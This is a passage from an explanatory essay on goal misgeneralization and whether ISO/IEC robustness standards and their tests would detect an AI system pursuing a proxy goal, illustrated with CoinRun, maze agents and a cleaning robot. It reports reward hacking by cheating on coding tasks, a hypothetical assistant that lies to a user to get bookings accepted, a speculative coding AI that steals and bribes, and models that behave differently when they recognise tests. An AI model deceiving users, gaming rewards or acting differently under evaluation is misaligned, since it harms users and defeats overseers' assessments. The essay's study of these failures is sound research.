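Refusing is hardly a goal either. But in another version, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, and training on one label again made performance on the other worse. A model has to know the right answer to do this reliably, so this version comes closer to the definition than the "always A" experiment. However, Barzdukas and colleagues put both characters into the model, and they say the result may not resemble natural failures. The result shows that a language model can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary training would cause it to.

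Several other recent results only resemble goal misgeneralization. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four experiments from 2026. In the closest one, models learned to use a prompt's style, rather than its content, to decide whether to behave safely. In another, the designers rewarded summaries for word overlap with a reference text, so models that exploited this measure were doing what the designers had rewarded. Training also rewarded the exploit in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The cheating carried over only partially to new settings.

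*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, starts to behave badly in general. In both cases, behaviour generalizes in an unintended way. But a model trained to give harmful advice learned to do so from its examples, whereas the CoinRun agent received points only for reaching the coin.

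## Does a wrong goal count as a loss of robustness?

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization generally class it as a robustness failure. Shah and colleagues describe it as a subset of the many ways a system can fail to generalize. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey called it an "objective robustness failure" in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, before it had its present name. But these researchers were not working from the ISO/IEC definition, so their usage doesn't settle whether a wrong goal counts as a loss of robustness under the standards.

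### The argument from the definition

The case that it does count has three premises:

1. A robust system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances.
2. Performance is how well the system does its intended task.
3. After a distribution shift, a system with a proxy goal does its intended task worse than before.

If all three premises are true, a system with a proxy goal is not robust. Premise 1 is the definition in Part 1. Premise 2 is the meaning of "performance" that Tamponi and colleagues adopt from ISO/IEC 25059, and premise 3 describes the CoinRun agent after the coin moved. In practice, though, each premise can cause problems for an assessor.

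### Which circumstances count

In practice, premise 1 covers only the domain and perturbations that the developers specify. If the makers of the cleaning robot test it in dim light and on wet floors but always put the crumbs under a table, they can truthfully report that it is robust to dim light and wet floors, even if it always drives to the nearest table, whether or not there are crumbs there.

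The makers could also define the domain as restaurants where every crumb lands under a table, and sell the robot only to those restaurants. The proxy goal and the intended goal would then lead to the same behaviour throughout the domain, so the robot would be robust within it. The wrong goal would do no harm until crumbs landed elsewhere, for example because a restaurant added armchairs.

The Part 3 draft gives careful organisations some help, because ISO/IEC requires every organisation using it to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness. It also suggests using the draft with ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. An organisation that knew about goal misgeneralization could list a proxy goal among those risks and then look for rooms where the crumbs are away from the tables, but one that had never heard of it would probably list only dirt, darkness and faulty sensors.

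Some circumstances come from the system itself. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously as it played. Its score rose as it got better at chopping, until it had cut down every tree in most copies of the game. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The agent's own chopping caused the drop, so an assessor who listed only outside disturbances would have missed it.

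### Which performance counts

Premise 2 holds only if the metric measures success at the intended task. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the far right, so the share of levels the agent finishes equals the share of coins it collects. This overlap can lead a developer to choose the wrong metric, just as it can lead the network to learn the wrong goal. After the coin moves, the agent still finishes nearly every level, so a developer who measures levels finished would see no drop.

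Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction from Ortega and colleagues between the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they build the system with) and the revealed objective (what best describes its behaviour). For the cleaning robot, the ideal objective is a clean floor, the design objective is a point for every crumb, and the revealed objective may be driving to the nearest table. If an assessor uses the design objective as the metric, the test can expose behaviour that departs from it, but not a flaw in the design objective itself, such as also giving the robot points for crumbs it has spilled.

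A capable system can influence the metric used to judge it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and acquired the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call, but the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. If the developer measures performance by the share of bookings Alice accepts, the assistant has maintained its performance. A better metric would compare each booking with what she originally asked for.

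### When the proxy succeeds by luck

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's reward is low in the test, so premise 3 is true by their definition. But an agent with a proxy goal can still do well in a particular test if the proxy often leads it to the coin anyway. Robustness is an ability, so a lucky score doesn't make such an agent robust, though the agent may well pass the assessment.

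Suppose an agent collects 95% of the coins in ordinary levels. In the test levels it reaches the far end 94% of the time, and it picks up a coin only if the coin is on its route. If q is the share of levels where that happens, then:

coins collected = 0.94 × q

With a threshold of 5 points, the agent passes if it collects more than 90% of the coins, so q must be above 0.90 / 0.94, or about 0.96. If the coin is off the route in 3% of the test levels, the agent collects 91% and passes. If it is off the route in 10%, the agent collects 85% and fails.

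The assessor can correct for luck by comparing the agent with one that ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated such a baseline by treating the coin as invisible. The correction works like the one in Cohen's kappa:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The trained agent of Armstrong and colleagues gets 59.13% of the coins, against a baseline of 55.50%. Its corrected score is 0.0363 / 0.4450, or about 0.08, where 1 would mean getting every coin. The raw figure overstates how well the agent still does its job, because nearly all of it is luck.

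### Two agents with the same drop

A wrong goal counts as a loss of robustness under Part 1's definition, provided the metric measures performance on the intended task and the test distinguishes that task from the proxy. However, the definition may not help anyone recognise that the goal is wrong.

Two hypothetical agents play a version of CoinRun in which an agent can continue to the end of the level after it picks up the coin.

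| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins collected, usual position | 95% | 95% |
| Coins collected, new positions | 60% | 60% |
| Levels finished, usual position | 95% | 95% |
| Levels finished, new positions | 94% | 60% |

Both agents' performance drops by 35 points, so an assessor who counts only coins can't tell them apart. Agent A still runs to the end of the level as well as before, and collects a coin when one happens to be on its way, as in 64% of the levels it finishes (0.94 × 0.64 ≈ 0.60). Agent B goes after the coin, but often dies because the detours take it over unfamiliar obstacles.

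The figures support this reading of agent B. If it also collected only the coins on its way to the end, and none in the levels it failed to finish, it would get about 38% (0.60 × 0.64) instead of 60%.

To separate the two failures, the assessor can calculate one drop for the intended reward R, here the share of coins collected, and another for a suspected proxy reward R′, here the share of levels finished:

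drop in R = R in expected conditions − R in changed conditions

drop in R′ = R′ in expected conditions − R′ in changed conditions

Both agents have a drop of 35 points in R, but R′ drops by 1 point for agent A and 35 for agent B. The drop in R measures how much intended performance the system has lost, and the drop in R′ helps to explain why. A large drop in R′ isn't a fault in itself, because an agent can do what its designers wanted without finishing the level. An agent that pursues only coins has no reason to continue to the end, so it might collect 94% of the coins and finish half of the levels, with drops of 1 point in R and 45 in R′.

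Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent died or got stuck, and how often it missed the coin and went to the end of the level. However, they took the first measurement in levels like those used in training, where the coin is usually at the end, and the second in levels where the coin had been moved. These results don't show whether moving the coin also reduced the agent's skill. Taking both measurements in the levels with the moved coin avoids this problem.

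The assessor still has to think of R′ beforehand. If nobody suspects that agent A is running to the end of the level, nobody counts finished levels, and agent A looks the same as agent B.

### Why the cause matters

An engineer who knows only that performance fell by 35 points will probably try to make the system more capable, for instance by improving how it plans. That could help agent B, but it may do nothing for agent A or make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why, using a system that plans ahead with two learned models. The transition model predicts what state each action will lead to, and the reward model estimates how good that state is. A more accurate transition model normally makes the system more competent in new conditions, but if the reward model is biased, the system also becomes better at reaching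 the wrong result.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model gives a high value to being at the table. The robot predicts its own movements badly, so in 40% of runs it misses the table and wanders about, picking up 20% of the crumbs beside the sofa by accident. In the other runs it picks up none of them:

crumbs collected = 0.40 × 20% = 8%

An engineer then improves the transition model, and the robot misses the table in only 5% of runs. It now collects 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, of those crumbs. Similarly, the forest was safe while the tree-chopping agent was clumsy.

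A wrong goal can also do more damage than a lost skill. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad results, whereas incompetence leads only to accidents. This understates the harm incompetence can do, since a car that fails to recognise pedestrians can kill someone. But in the game with the coloured spheres, the wrong goal did do more damage than incompetence would have. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, far more than the one that followed its misleading partner.

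Many common metrics don't show this difference because they can't go below zero. A cleaning robot that sits in a corner collects 0% of the crumbs, and so does one that skilfully sweeps the ornaments off every shelf. A metric that subtracts points for damage would give the second robot a lower score.

A proxy goal can also become harmful because the system grows more capable. Shah and colleagues tell a deliberately speculative story about a programming AI whose goal is to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later the system has learned enough to steal money and bribe people to click. They think the story is implausible as written, though they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The system's performance, measured by the share of its code that people accept, would improve throughout.

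### Proposals to divide robustness in two

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes treating robustness as two quantities, roughly capabilities and alignment. The first concerns whether the system stays competent in new conditions, and the second whether it still pursues the objective it was trained on. Agent A has lost only alignment, and agent B has lost only capabilities.

More robustness is therefore not always better. Mikulik suggests that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't allow for that preference, because it counts any system that maintains its performance as better than one that doesn't. Strictly, though, there is no contradiction, because agent A maintains its skill at running to the end, which isn't performance in the sense of premise 2.

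Mikulik concedes that treating robustness as a single quantity has the advantage of clear metrics, such as the performance drop. The two-dimensional version had no obvious metrics. The drops in R and R′ are at best a rough substitute that works when someone has guessed the proxy.

A reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested a way to measure the capability half with less reliance on human judgement. An assessor would use software to infer the reward the system seems to pursue in the new conditions, train a new system until it does equally well on that reward, and count the training steps. For agent A, the inferred reward would be something like reaching the end of the level, which takes a lot of training. For a robot stuck against a wall, it might be staying at the wall, which takes very little. Inferring the reward is the weak point of the method. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean that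 the system is skilled, because erratic behaviour can be hard to reproduce too.

Langosco and colleagues also credit the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who used the term "objective robustness failure" in 2020. In Hubinger's scheme, a system has capability robustness if it performs well in new conditions on its behavioural objective, the one it appears to pursue. It has objective robustness if pursuing that behavioural objective as well as possible would also serve the objective it was trained on.

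This scheme depends on how the assessor identifies the behavioural objective. The previous section described R*, a reward that any given policy maximises. If the assessor allows R*, agent B is perfectly capable, because it dies exactly where R* rewards dying, and its problem becomes a wrong objective. If the assessor measures capability by the number of coins, agent A has lost capability too. The scheme can distinguish lost capability from a wrong objective only when the assessor compares a few plausible objectives, such as collecting coins and reaching the end, and excludes those that merely restate what the agent did.

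Langosco and colleagues later renamed "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid having two names for one thing and partly to prevent confusion with wrongly specified rewards.

### The case against a new category

A sceptic can reply that goal misgeneralization is an ordinary failure to generalise, which machine learning already has enough terms for. Shah and colleagues themselves place it within the broader robustness problems that researchers discuss as distribution shift, underspecification (when the training data fits several different solutions) and spurious correlation. A network that recognises wolves by the snow around them and an agent that finds coins by running right both rely on something that happened to accompany the right answer. More varied training data is a standard remedy for both.

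*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts the distinction in the abstract but considers it often hard to draw in practice, because a wrong goal may also lead to a loss of capability. For example, a cleaning robot that always drives to the nearest table may go round in circles in a home without one. It then collects few crumbs and reaches no table, so both drops are large and the assessor would conclude that the robot has lost its skill. The review also argues that, to the extent that the two failures occur together, companies are unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals.

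That last argument is reasonable for failures that developers see before release. It is less reassuring about agent A, which is fully competent and looks faultless until the coin moves. It also depends on somebody having already tested the system in the conditions that matter.

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader objects that two dimensions seem no better than one if nobody can split a policy into a goal and a method of planning. Another commenter answers that behaviour alone may not determine the split, but that people usually have other information. For example, if a robot plans by searching for good movements and the search is too hard for it in a new place, the fault clearly lies in the planning, since a person wrote the reward and it is therefore known. With a learned system, developers can try a little extra training or a different prompt and see whether the missing skill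 appears.

The same commenter expects capability failures to fade as systems grow and alignment failures to get worse. If so, that would be a strong reason to treat the two separately, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the "always A" experiment, the larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, while Llama 3.1 8B did not.

The sceptic is right that a pass-or-fail decision doesn't require a new category, since both agents have lost 35 points and neither should pass. But whoever repairs the system needs to know which failure it is. Langosco and colleagues defend the category on similar grounds, comparing it to adversarial failures, which also have distinct causes and pose distinct problems. The comparison is apt here because the Part 3 draft has a separate measure for adversarial robustness, even though an adversarial error is also just a loss of performance.

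### "Its goal" in Part 2

Clause 5.2 of Part 2 does mention goals. It describes a neural network as a type of AI agent, which senses its environment and acts on it "towards achieving certain goals". A network is "capable of achieving its goal only if it is operating on appropriate inputs", and the notion of a domain is meant to capture this limitation.

"Its goal" could mean the goal that the designers gave the network or the goal that it learned. If it means the designers' goal, the CoinRun agent fails when the coin moves, and the passage's only explanation is that the inputs were not appropriate. That explanation is strained unless "appropriate" simply means "like the training levels", because the levels still have the same format, scenery and obstacles. If it means the learned goal, the agent succeeds, because it reaches the end of the level. Either way, the passage takes the goal as given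 and addresses only whether the inputs are appropriate.

The wording probably wasn't meant to be read this closely. The passage introduces the idea of a domain, and image quality and format are sensible concerns for an image classifier. In the same passage, ISO/IEC recommends that the specification of a domain be sufficient for the system to carry out its tasks "as intended", which supports the first reading.

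But the advice that follows is hard to apply to a system with a proxy goal. According to the same clause, establishing a domain involves specifying all the data attributes that are essential for the network to achieve its goal. The cleaning robot's makers would work these out from the goal they intended. They might list the size and colour of the crumbs, the lighting and the type of floor. They would have no reason to list the distance from each crumb to the nearest table, because a robot that looks for crumbs doesn't need it. But that distance determines whether the robot they built picks anything up.

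## Which of the tests would reveal a wrong goal?

Suppose an assessor receives the CoinRun agent without knowing that the coin was at the far right in every training level. Neither ISO/IEC nor any published study seems to have applied the standards' methods to such a case. The verdicts in the table are therefore an interpretation, based on the definitions in Part 2 and the Part 3 draft and on the results of experiments on the agent.

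| Method | Likely result with an ordinary specification | What would reveal the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Pass | Only reading the pass as a fault |
| Sensitivity | Pass | A requirement that the action change when the coin moves |
| Relevance | Unclear | Comparing screens that differ only in the coin |
| Reachability | Pass | Naming "at the end of the level without the coin" as a bad state |
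| Performance drop | Pass, or a drop from lost skill | Test levels with the coin away from the end |
| Field trial | Depends on which levels occur | A level with a moved coin, and an observer who understands the miss |

### Stability and sensitivity

In a stability test, the assessor checks whether the agent chooses the same action before and after a change to the screen. It should if the colours are dimmed or a little noise is added, since neither affects where the agent should go, but a moved coin may call for a different action. Suppose the assessor moves the coin from in front of the agent to behind it in 1,000 screens, and the agent's most likely action stays the same in 970. The agent would score 97% for stability because it ignores the coin.

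An assessor could run something like that test by accident. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC suggests checking whether a network's output stays the same under rotations or symmetries of an image. In a mirrored CoinRun level, the coin is at the far left. An agent that runs left to get it would fail this check, and an agent that always runs right would pass.

A sensitivity requirement normally limits how much the output may vary, so an agent that ignores the coin meets it easily. To expose the fault, the assessor has to set a minimum instead. On screens with a clear path in both directions, one could require:

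P(move left, coin behind) − P(move left, coin ahead) ≥ 0.5

If the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, the agent clearly fails. The draft allows such requirements, since one of its examples for language software specifies which way the output should change. But the assessor has to realise that the coin's position should affect the action and that the agent might ignore it.

### Relevance: what attribution shows

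Relevance seems more promising, because it concerns which parts of the input influence the output. A common technique is attribution, which divides one of the network's outputs among the things that contributed to it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. They applied attribution to the network's "value", its estimate of the chance of completing the level. Coins usually contributed positively and enemies negatively, as expected if the agent had learned to seek coins.

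It had not. When other researchers later moved the coin, the same network ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

One reason for caution is that every ordinary level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so training does not determine how much each should count. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Two networks could both achieve this:

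| | Coin | Wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Network 2 | +3 | −1 | +2 |

An assessor who saw the figures for network 2 might conclude that the network responds negatively to walls, although its estimates match those of network 1 whenever the coin and the wall appear together.

An apparent coin detector may also respond to other things. On one screen, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network registered a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. Also, the policy determines the action, not the value, and the two seemed to follow different proxies in the permeable-wall experiment.

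Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for their own agent. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they acknowledge that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin. They also compared the agent's value estimates on 950 screens from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This comparison is a sensitivity test, and it was more informative than the maps because it separated the coin's effect from the wall's.

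A network can also represent the intended goal in detail and still pursue another one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent trained with the cheese always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

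The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze, with higher numbers near the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the numbers with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

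The agent's choice depended partly on distance, but an assessor who saw only these channels could easily conclude that its goal was the cheese. Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as that between the cheese and the corner, to predict the choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" was correct in 71.4%. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If so, an assessor who moved the cheese only a short way might never see the agent pursue the wrong goal.

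Failing to find a detector is also weak evidence that the network lacks one. Mini and colleagues could often draw the agent to a place in the maze by setting the matching number in one of the 11 channels to a high value. Moving the cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of detecting it. Hilton and colleagues met the same difficulty when they edited their network to ignore buzzsaws, the spinning blades in CoinRun. The edit raised the agent's failures at buzzsaws from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, but making the blades invisible to the unedited network raised them to 32.20%.

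Attribution may also work worst on networks trained with little variety, which is where an assessor most needs it. Hilton and colleagues found few interpretable features in networks trained on only 100 levels, and many in networks trained on 100,000. They suggest that networks develop interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training, though they call this idea "highly unproven". If it is right, a network is unlikely to develop a clear, separate feature for a coin that never moves in training.

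### Reachability, performance drops and field trials

The result of a reachability test depends on the list of bad states. The obvious ones in CoinRun are falling into lava and touching a monster, and the agent is good at avoiding both. If the assessor adds "at the end of the level without the coin", and the agent ends up there in 30% of levels with a moved coin, ten such levels would almost certainly reveal it:

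probability of no example in ten levels = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Requiring that the agent *can* reach the coin would not help, because it often does so by accident. Proving that a better agent never misses the coin would be much harder than finding an example of a miss. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, whereas the control networks in the verification competition had a few thousand.

The draft suggests testing for performance drops with image perturbations such as noise, lighting and weather. Blurring a CoinRun screen leaves the coin at the end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end still collects it, and any drop in performance comes from lost skill. To reveal a wrong goal, the assessor needs a second set of levels with the coin elsewhere.

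Even then, an average can hide the fault. Suppose the agent collects 95% of coins in ordinary levels and 59% in levels with a moved coin, and only 2% of the test levels are of the second kind:

overall score = 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 59 ≈ 94.3%

A drop of 0.7 points would pass almost any threshold. If the assessor evaluates the levels with a moved coin as a separate part of the domain, the drop is 36 points.

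People who watch a field trial can notice things nobody specified, such as an agent running straight past a coin, but only if such a case occurs during the trial. If 1% of levels have a moved coin, people who watch 50 levels have a 39% chance of seeing at least one moved coin. The agent still picks up about 59% of moved coins, so their chance of seeing a miss is only about 19%. Even if they see one, they may put it down to clumsiness.

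### How candidate proxies multiply

Tests of sensitivity, reachability and performance drops can all reveal the agent's wrong goal, but only if the tester suspects that the agent is heading for the end of the level, or samples widely enough to include levels where the coin is somewhere else.

The number of goals to suspect grows quickly. In training, the coin is yellow, round, at the far right and next to a wall. Any combination of these four features could define the target:

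candidate targets = 2⁴ − 1 = 15

The designers mean "yellow and round", which leaves 14 others. Ten features that always occur together would give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 candidates. This count omits goals that don't concern an object, such as "keep moving right", which is probably what the agent learned.

If the goal is a combination of the listed features, the assessor can find it with far fewer tests. Each test offers an object that lacks only one feature, such as a round yellow object next to a wall at the far left. If the agent ignores it, being at the far right is part of the goal. Four such tests are enough to tell the 15 candidates apart.

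Trained agents seem to have more graded preferences than this, so testing them requires more runs. Brown and Young needed 27,600 runs per agent to compare the 276 pairs formed by 24 objects (six shapes in four colours). If the objects also came in five sizes, there would be 120 objects, 7,140 pairs and 714,000 runs. Brown and Young also developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. This could help an assessor decide which pairs to test first, but someone would still have to decide which features to include.

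### Breaking correlations on purpose

An assessor can sometimes reveal a proxy without guessing exactly what it is, by varying everything that should make no difference to the intended goal. If the makers of the cleaning robot scatter crumbs at random across many floors, the distance from each crumb to the nearest table also varies, even if nobody has thought about tables.

Language models may help with the cases that people overlook. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo records of a maze agent's runs and asked how the agent's training might lead it to generalise badly. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. They had prompted the model to look for this kind of failure, and its training data may have included descriptions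 of the original maze experiment. Still, this is a good result for a model that newer ones have far surpassed, and adding such a query to any assessment would take little effort.

Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better run from each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a new reward model on these choices and used it for the last third of the agent's training in the original mazes. The agent generalised better for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could be. It did not improve when the region was a single square, so that the cheese was always in the corner. Knowing about a proxy was therefore not enough to correct it when the proxy and the goal always coincided in training.

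They also report the agent's "capability" separately from its success in new mazes, which is a good idea, but they measure capability by its reward in training. An agent that got stuck in every new maze would have the same capability score as one that ran skilfully to the wrong corner. A better measure would be how often the agent reaches either the cheese or the corner in the new mazes.

### Searching for the worst levels

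An assessor can also search for levels where the agent does badly compared with what is possible. Regret measures this shortfall:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

A maze agent that scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise might learn to always go to the corner. Ordinary training may not correct this agent if few mazes have the cheese outside the corner, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues add an adversary, a program that selects training levels with high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. The adversary would concentrate on mazes with the cheese outside the corner, where the regret is 1, and the agent could then improve only by learning to go to the cheese.

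This approach is called minimax regret, because training minimises the maximum regret that the adversary can cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it prevents goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, then:

regret in any mix of levels ≤ ε

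This includes the mix that the agent meets after release, as long as the adversary could have chosen those levels too.

The adversary has to look for high regret, not just a low score. If it looked only for low scores, it could select mazes in which a wall blocks the way to the cheese. Every agent scores 0 in those mazes, so the regret is also 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

In the experiments, all the regret-based methods led the mouse to the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes. Standard training needed about 10%. The strongest version modified existing levels and used an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

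The weaker versions failed when levels with the cheese away from the corner were too rare. A method that only replays earlier levels can't prevent the failure if the cheese is in the corner in all of them. When the researchers let the adversary make changes that could separate the cheese from the corner, the method could prevent the failure even if the original set had no levels where they were apart.

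In keys and chests, one of the more advanced methods did worse than standard training because it underestimated the regret, using the best score so far in a level as the best possible score. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary passes over a level the agent needs to train on.

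Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training, but an assessor could run the same kind of search on a finished agent. The assessor would need to know the intended reward but wouldn't have to name the proxy, which is a considerable advantage over the other tests. The search would naturally extend the draft's methods for finding rare failures, varying whole levels instead of the noise on a single image. However, the level generator must be able to move the coin, and the reward must be correct even in strange levels its designers never considered.

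### Learning several reward hypotheses

Armstrong and colleagues had their software work out the possible goals itself. It was given ordinary CoinRun levels with their rewards, and images without rewards from the first 50 steps of 50 levels where the coin had been moved. By comparing the two sets, it produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one amounting to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the intended one.

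The table shows the results in 50,000 new levels. On the corrected score from the previous section, 0 means no better than a program that simply moves right, and 1 means getting every coin.

| Agent | Coins collected | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 0.08 |
| Agent that pursues the average of both rewards | 65.42% | 0.22 |
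| Agent with the reward a person chose | 71.70% | 0.36 |

Armstrong and colleagues' claim that this solves the CoinRun challenge is too strong, because the agent misses more than a quarter of the coins. The evidence comes from one game, and other researchers can't easily check the algorithm because it is proprietary. Above all, the software received levels in which somebody had already moved the coin.

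The idea could still be useful in an assessment, because here software suggested the proxy. A person can choose between two candidates with one yes-or-no answer. Choosing would take at least four answers for the 15 combinations of features and ten for 1,023, so the human effort grows slowly if the software lists the right candidates.

### How far these tests apply to language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin to explain how a general-purpose AI model might acquire a goal its developers did not intend. The tests are harder to transfer to such a model. An assessor can list and change what varies in CoinRun levels because a program generates them, but nobody can do the same for everything people might type to a chatbot.

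In the "always A" experiment, shuffling the answers revealed the shortcut, but Mishra and colleagues knew about it because they had planted it. Checking a repair was harder. After another 200 steps of training on maths problems with shuffled answers, some of the affected models looked normal on maths but still favoured A on other subjects. Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for about 84% of the 50 general-knowledge questions, and two copies of Llama 3.2 3B chose it for 76% and 72%. An assessor who repeated only the maths test could therefore approve a model that still had the shortcut.

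Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should also be better adversaries, which is a reason to expect searches for bad cases to improve. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score for every prompt. Such a score exists for a maths problem or a program with a complete set of tests, but not for a question about whether to leave a job. If another model supplies the score, its errors can misdirect the search, as the wrong estimates did in keys and chests.

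Barzdukas and colleagues built models whose behaviour depended on the date in the task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved a model's results for that year, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 improved its results for that year but not for 2027. A tester who suspects that the date matters can easily put a later one in a prompt. Imitating real use convincingly is harder, and Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that advanced models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. If a model's behaviour depends on that distinction, even a very large set of test prompts may show only the behaviour the developers wanted. The Part 3 draft's requirement to collect data from actual use would help if somebody checks what the model did as well as whether its inputs have changed.
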